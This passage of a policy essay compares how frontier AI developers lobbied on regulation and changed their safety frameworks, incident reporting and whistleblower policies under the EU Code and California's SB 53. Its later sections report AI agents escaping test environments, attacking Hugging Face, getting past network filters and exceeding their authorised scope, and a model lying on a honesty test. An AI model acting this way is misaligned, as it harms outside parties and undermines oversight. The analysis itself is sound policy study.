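Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It doesn't require signatories to report to any authority, and it sets no limit on risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. The accord and the EU's Code both favor outside evaluators, but only the Code is backed by a law that makes a company explain itself if it ignores them.

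Three weeks later, Leading the Future was still spending millions to elect candidates who opposed restrictions on AI. By early December, Congress did not seem close to adopting the rules OpenAI had asked for.

### The companies side by side

| | AI Act, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | US state laws, 2025–26 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wanted lighter duties for general-purpose systems | Opposed | Signed | Sought one federal rule; later backed state laws until Congress acts | Called for binding federal rules; signed accord |
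| Anthropic | Little public role | Cautious support after amendments | Signed | Backed SB 53; opposed pre-emption | Called for a slower pace; signed accord |
| Google | Wanted the main duties on companies that apply AI | Opposed | Signed, with objections | Supported pre-emption | Signed accord |
| Meta | Opposed strict rules for models | Opposed | Refused | Supported pre-emption; funded state campaigns | Saw no need for a joint slowdown; signed accord |
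| xAI | Founded that year; little role | Musk supported it | Signed safety chapter only | Sued California over a law on disclosing training data | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay; signed accord |
| Mistral | Opposed rules for models | No prominent role | Signed, after asking for a delay | No prominent role | Signed the Paris Call, but not the White House accord |

### Three explanations for supporting regulation

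A company may support regulation because its leaders fear what the technology could do. It may want a mild, uniform rule in place of the stricter or conflicting ones it expects otherwise. Or it may hope the rule will hurt its rivals more than itself. These motives can coexist in one company, and even in one person, but they predict different behaviour.

If a company is mainly concerned about risk, it should support strict rules as well as mild ones, even when it faces no prospect of a worse law, and should accept burdens that its rivals avoid. If it mainly wants a mild uniform rule, its support should grow as stricter laws become likely, and it should try to soften or override those laws. If it seeks an advantage, it should favour duties that it already meets or can easily afford, and resist those that would restrict its own business.

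OpenAI's record up to 2025 best fits a preference for a mild uniform rule. It asked for federal regulation when California had a bill ready, and for recognition of the EU's Code when California had another. OpenAI opposed the audits in SB 1047 but endorsed a law on auditors two years later. Concern about risk explains this only if the company became more worried in between. It may have, since OpenAI gives the recent jump in capabilities as its reason, and its own models had just broken into another company. But by September 2026 pre-emption had failed repeatedly and a third state had adopted a frontier law, so a company that only wanted uniformity would also have taken its own proposal to Congress. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look responsible. We therefore can't tell from the change in September 2026 which motive mattered.

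Anthropic's lobbying is the hardest to explain by the theory that companies just want one mild rule. It paid at least $40 million to a group that defends the states' right to regulate, while New York and Illinois were adding duties that apply to Anthropic itself. Concern about risk would explain this, but so would the search for an advantage. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and test results before any law required them, so such a law demands little new work from it and may demand much more from a less careful rival. It also sells its models partly on its reputation for caution. Amodei's proposal for a slower pace could have either motive too, because a slowdown protects whoever is ahead. The evidence against concern as the only motive is that in 2024 Anthropic asked California to give up the power to act before a disaster, which is when a safety law is most useful. Anthropic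 argued, reasonably, that early enforcement would lock in rules nobody yet knew how to write, but OpenAI could have made the same argument.

Google has mostly acted like a large company that wants few rules, and the same rules everywhere. It supported pre-emption, opposed SB 1047 and signed the Code with a list of complaints. Its leaders may be concerned about risk, but any such concern has not led the company to support a strict law that it could have avoided.

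Meta has supported almost no binding regulation, though it did sign the White House accord, the mildest and most uniform text on offer. Its opposition deserves the same scrutiny as other companies' support. For years, Meta let anyone download its leading models, which makes duties to keep control of a model much harder to meet, so self-interest could explain its position. Honest disagreement could also explain it, since Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued in public for years that fears of AI destroying humanity were unfounded.

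xAI divides its support in a way that concern about risk would predict, accepting safety rules and fighting those on copyright and training data. Musk also backed SB 1047 although it would have covered his company. On the other hand, he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, in the same month that he incorporated xAI, which then had everything to gain from a pause by the leaders. He had been warning about AI for almost a decade by then, so this doesn't prove that he was insincere.

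Mistral's behaviour can be explained without assuming that it was concerned about risk. It opposed rules for models when it was trying to catch up with much richer companies, and asked for a delay when the rules were about to apply. It signed the Code once a delay was no longer possible, when signing was the most predictable way to comply. Mistral may well have believed that the rules were bad for Europe, but it was also the European company with the most to gain from avoiding them.

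Critics close to the White House accept only the third explanation, that developers want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, NDTV reported. The texts support this view less than the critics suppose, because OpenAI's proposal leaves out start-ups and the main duties in the American state laws apply only above $500 million of revenue. Such rules can still burden a company that is about to reach the frontier, but such a company is more like xAI in 2024 than a firm of twenty people.

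Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the companies' warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be part of their marketing, according to AWP. She added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her point suggests that holding back a finished product is better evidence that a company believes its warnings than any statement about legislation, because holding it back costs money immediately.

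The planned proceedings in Brussels will provide another. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that neither company had immediately commented. OpenAI has asked Congress for a duty to warn the victims when a model breaks out during an evaluation. If OpenAI or Anthropic now argues that the AI Act does not apply to evaluations, it may be right about the law, and any company facing a fine is entitled to say so. But a company that mainly feared the risk would have good reason to accept the Commission's reading and dispute only whether its precautions were adequate.

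## Whether the prospect of law has changed what developers do

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when no law required a developer to have a safety framework. By late 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The EU and California were turning similar promises into law at the same time. That timing is weak evidence that the laws caused the increase, because the leading developers started before they had to, and several have withdrawn their strongest promises since the laws took effect.

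### Three effects of law, and how to tell them apart

The simplest effect is compliance, where a company does something because a law in force requires it. A company may also prepare for a law it expects, to avoid rebuilding its procedures in a hurry. Or it may restrain itself in the hope that lawmakers will not regulate it.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this last kind of behaviour for polluting companies. In the model, consumers who want regulation must first bear the cost of organising politically. Companies can discourage them from organising by cleaning up voluntarily, because a law would then achieve less.

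Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, consumers campaign and end up 6 better off. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 7, a law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign costs, so consumers don't campaign. The companies avoid the strict law, and in this example consumers do better too, with 7 instead of 6.

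The economists also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership had grown. That fits the theory, although the companies may also have been trying to avoid the bad publicity that a large conservation movement can create.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law. In its experiments, modest environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

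| Effect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Compliance | The change follows the legal date, matches the wording of the rule and appears mainly at companies the rule covers |
| Preparation | The change comes before the date but after the rule became likely, and companies drop it if lawmakers drop the rule |
| Forestalling a law | Companies do more when the threat of legislation grows, and cite their efforts as a reason not to legislate |

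There is little good evidence on whether the prospect of law has changed what frontier developers do. There are few companies to compare, and nearly all the leading ones sell in Europe and do business in California, so there is no similar group outside the reach of both EU and California law. Companies also choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. If signatories behave better than others, it may be because companies already following most of the code were more willing to sign.

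Lawmakers also borrowed from the companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the American state laws and the Code as built around voluntary frameworks. In April 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, which compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove that the companies do what they describe, but they make it less likely that the ideas came from the Code.

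Developers can also have commercial reasons for restraint. Lyon noted that cutting pollution may save a company money if the pollution is a sign of wasteful production. Similarly, cautious business customers are more willing to buy a model that is harder to misuse.

### What changed in the safety frameworks

The wording of the frameworks is better evidence of legal influence than their number. Seven outside experts graded company practice for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, mostly public documents, along with survey answers from five of the companies. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and could not verify what companies told it, but it published its evidence in detail.

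| Company | Position on the EU Code | Latest public framework | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | April 2026 | 2.66 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Signed | April 2025 | 2.28 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | April 2026 | 2.01 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Refused | April 2026 | 1.32 | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | No public position | None | 0.88 | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | None | 0.87 | 0.5 |
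| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | August 2025 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | None | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Signed | None | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The four companies that signed the whole Code average 1.82, and the other five average 0.84. That gap is weak evidence of the Code's effect, because the three leaders were also ahead in the previous edition. Mistral signed the Code and came last. Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and fell from fourth to seventh.

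The Code requires signatories with covered models to write a framework, but does not always require them to publish it. Mistral may therefore have kept its promise by giving the AI Office a framework that the experts never saw.

Google's latest framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. Manipulation is one of the four risks the Code requires its signatories to address, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Anthropic's document for complying with California's SB 53 shows similar signs of European influence. When the company announced the document in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The March 2026 version also has thresholds for harmful manipulation, although the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's approach to that risk as still exploratory.

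Meta's documents contain the clearest sign of California's influence. Meta now plans, where appropriate, to give "relevant authorities" summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, much as SB 53 requires. The law also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for reporting dangers, and it described those dangers in the same words.

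That match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Meta's lawyers, at least, were working from the statute. It is less certain that the law explains the rest of Meta's improvement, because the experts also noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership.

Longer frameworks are not necessarily stricter. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem they found is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them, so a law requiring companies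 to keep their commitments would do little to enforce these.

### Anthropic's two frameworks and the lost pledge to pause

Anthropic is the best example of a developer preparing for binding law. On 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect, it became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said that much of the plan described practices it had followed for years, and that it would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It also argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such commitments as models improved or competition grew.

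Anthropic publicly dropped its best-known commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had promised that the company would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

By then, the AI Act's duties had applied for more than six months and SB 53 for almost eight weeks, but neither law prevented the change. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law. For Anthropic, that framework was the compliance document, and the pledge to pause was in the other document.

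Gallagher argues that this arrangement left only the vague commitments enforceable. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks broken safety promises, and her description of the compliance framework as having no binding safeguards may be a little harsh, since the Future of Life Institute's summary of the March version mentions required safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But her main point holds, because a company that wanted to bind itself could have put the pledge in the document that California can enforce.

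Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, says Anthropic changed it because the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". In his account, admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

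Competition is a simpler explanation than the idea that the original pledge was an attempt to forestall regulation and lost its purpose once the law had passed. The theory would predict that sequence, but it fits Anthropic's other behaviour badly. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying that advances in AI would not wait for a consensus in Washington, and a company trying to prevent a law does not usually endorse it. Competition also explains the behaviour of the companies that opposed regulation.

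OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, before the Act's duties applied. The new version lets the company lower some requirements to account for risks that competitors' models already create, provided it acknowledges the change publicly, shows that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keeps its safeguards stronger than its competitors'. The institute's experts found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

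European law preserves part of the lost pledge, because the Code's rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk makes no exception for a company that is falling behind its competitors. But competition can influence which risks a company judges acceptable.

There is more reason to suspect companies of trying to forestall law when they act together. The large American developers all promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks and follow them. If they hoped to avoid legislation, they failed in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, but they may still have influenced what lawmakers wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. The veto probably influenced SB 53 more than the frameworks did, but the frameworks gave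 legislators a mild model that companies could hardly call unworkable.

### Published reports on models

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, as several had done voluntarily for years. It is harder to tell whether the reports have improved.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model and how people use it. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models.

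Companies' average score fell just as the Act's duties began, partly because the researchers had made the test harder. They left only nine indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, so the two averages don't measure the same thing. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some of the decline was real, because companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed earlier. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but did not in 2025.

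The index is also too early to measure the Act's effect. The companies chose their models as of May 2025, before the Code existed. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. They were no more open about the training inputs that the Act requires them to document. This suggests that the companies that chose to sign were already somewhat more open.

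Whether a developer must publish a report can depend on what counts as a new model, as a dispute over Google shows. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that works through hard problems at length. Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out additional safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. Google has not confirmed this, but if she is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days without the report that California requires.

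### The first allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project made a more direct accusation against OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required for such models. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

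OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had only indirect tests for the ability, not a definitive one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

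OpenAI's reading may be what it originally meant, but one weakness in its defence is that it could easily have removed the ambiguity before the release, since SB 53 allows revisions. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the model's safety report, after classifying the model as high-risk.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

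In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise limit. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. California could not have penalised the broken promise because SB 53 was not yet in force. It has been able to penalise such breaches since January 2026, which gives companies a reason either to obey precise limits or to avoid publishing them.

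### Outside testing and security

The Future of Life Institute found little independent testing in June 2026, ten months after the Act's duties began. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. The experts saw no independent audit at Anthropic and no formal audit at Google DeepMind, and they noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Payment alone does not make a tester dependent, since all auditors need to be paid, but the companies revealed little about which testers could publish their findings and what they could include.

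OpenAI had the broadest programme of outside tests and was the only company to explain how those tests related to internal use. It disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model the index examined.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there were no standard audits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but none of this evidence shows that companies were already preparing for them.

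Law could add most in security, because voluntary effort was weakest there. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies did best at keeping their earlier voluntary promises on measures such as watermarks, which identify AI-generated content, and worst on protecting model weights. The theory of forestalling could explain this difference, since voters can see watermarks but not how well a company protects its servers. Outsiders can't tell whether the Code's security rules have improved security, because companies rarely publish details of their defences.

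### Incident reports and whistleblowers

For years, developers have published reports on criminals, propagandists and hackers who misused their products. OpenAI has done so since February 2024, long before any AI law required it. These reports are useful, but they usually describe customers the company has caught. Whether a company reports incidents caused by its own mistakes is a better test of its openness.

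In 2026 the leading developers varied widely in how prepared they were to report such incidents. Anthropic's compliance framework sets out who investigates an event, when it counts as serious under the EU's or California's rules, and how the company reports it in time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although SB 53 had required incident reports for months and OpenAI had signed a Code with deadlines as short as two days. OpenAI was still bound by those duties, and it informed the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before it told the public. But its answer to the Institute suggests that it had not fully prepared for the two laws.

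The incident reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen mentioned to ECO are some evidence of compliance, because companies get no public credit for confidential reports. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how many incidents went unreported.

The timing of changes to whistleblower policies is consistent with SB 53 having had an effect. OpenAI's current policy dates from January 2026, when the law took effect, and Anthropic updated its own in February and March. But OpenAI had already published a policy in October 2024, after criticism of agreements that stopped former employees from speaking about the company.

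The policies also have gaps in areas the law covers. SB 53 requires a channel for anonymous reports and monthly updates to the person who made the report. Of the four highest-scoring companies, only Anthropic got credit for letting investigators and anonymous staff write to each other. Only OpenAI got full marks for promising feedback within three months, and Anthropic and Meta got no marks for this. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so the companies may have internal rules it did not see.

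A policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats the people who use it. Meta's policy scored almost as well as OpenAI's, but the experts criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The most expensive changes came after models escaped from their test environments. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and reports by Reuters, Axios, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

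| Date | What happened | Safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack in July |
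| 31 August | Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Models had broken out of misconfigured tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got past network filters, or agents had probed US government websites; accounts differ |
| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

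These measures are serious, because a leading developer that pauses training for two weeks loses time it can't recover, and a shelved model earns no revenue. Neither company appears to have cited a legal duty as its reason.

Law may still have played a part. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the "critical" level until safeguards are in place. SB 53 makes such a framework binding, so OpenAI would have taken a legal risk by continuing unchanged in August. The Code also gave it a reason not to, and the Commission had just gained the power to impose fines.

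The incidents are nevertheless enough to explain the change. On 20 July, almost two weeks before the Commission gained its new powers, OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and began to contain them. Breaking into someone else's computers is also illegal under much older laws, and a victim can sue. A developer whose agents had just done it would have had good reason to stop them even without any AI law, and OpenAI also had customers to reassure.

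Internal messages or board minutes from August could show what the companies' lawyers advised. The companies' answers to the Commission's November questions might contain some of that evidence, but they are not public.

In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but by the end of August it had paused some of its riskiest training anyway. Making or dropping a promise is therefore an imperfect guide to what a company will do. However, these pauses came after models had broken into other organisations' systems, whereas the original pledge was meant to stop a company before that point.

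### Paperwork, secrecy and competition

Some critics argue that frontier AI laws turn safety work into paperwork. Anthropic's two frameworks and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex both support this criticism, since penalties for broken promises encourage developers to make vague ones. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably pass Anthropic on its compliance framework because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy. The Future of Life Institute's experts, who favour strict laws, also warned that audits and safety duties could become box-ticking exercises.

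A related worry is that legal duties discourage companies from disclosing more than the minimum, though the evidence for this is weaker. Companies have become more secretive about training data, but lawsuits from authors and publishers are an older reason for that. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The AI Act's disclosure rules are a minor influence by comparison, and they push companies to disclose more.

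The public summaries of training data are the strongest case of compliance, because the leading developers had published nothing comparable before the Act required it and hurried to do so as the date for fines approached. But they left out the list of websites, the part most likely to cause them trouble.

The opposite claim is that only law can restrain developers when they compete. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard voluntary safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not pay for restraint that competitors did not share. Karnofsky's explanation of Anthropic's change comes close to conceding that they were right. OpenAI's request to California in August 2026 is also consistent with the claim. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted SB 53 to require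 developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that the models might break into someone else's systems. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that this could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the request makes sense only if a law would bind those competitors more firmly than a promise does.

A law can protect a careful company from less careful competitors only if it specifies what companies must do. Under SB 53, a developer that writes a strict framework must follow it, while a competitor may write a loose one and follow that. The careful company can then lose ground without anyone breaking the law. Competitive pressure now bears on how strict a framework companies write rather than on whether they follow it.

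Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends this flexibility by arguing that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. He is probably right about lawmakers, but Gallagher replies that somebody other than the companies could write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board of experts sets the rules under a federal regulator's oversight, so no company writes the standards for its own audit. The voluntary verification organisations in California's SB 813 are a small step towards such a system.
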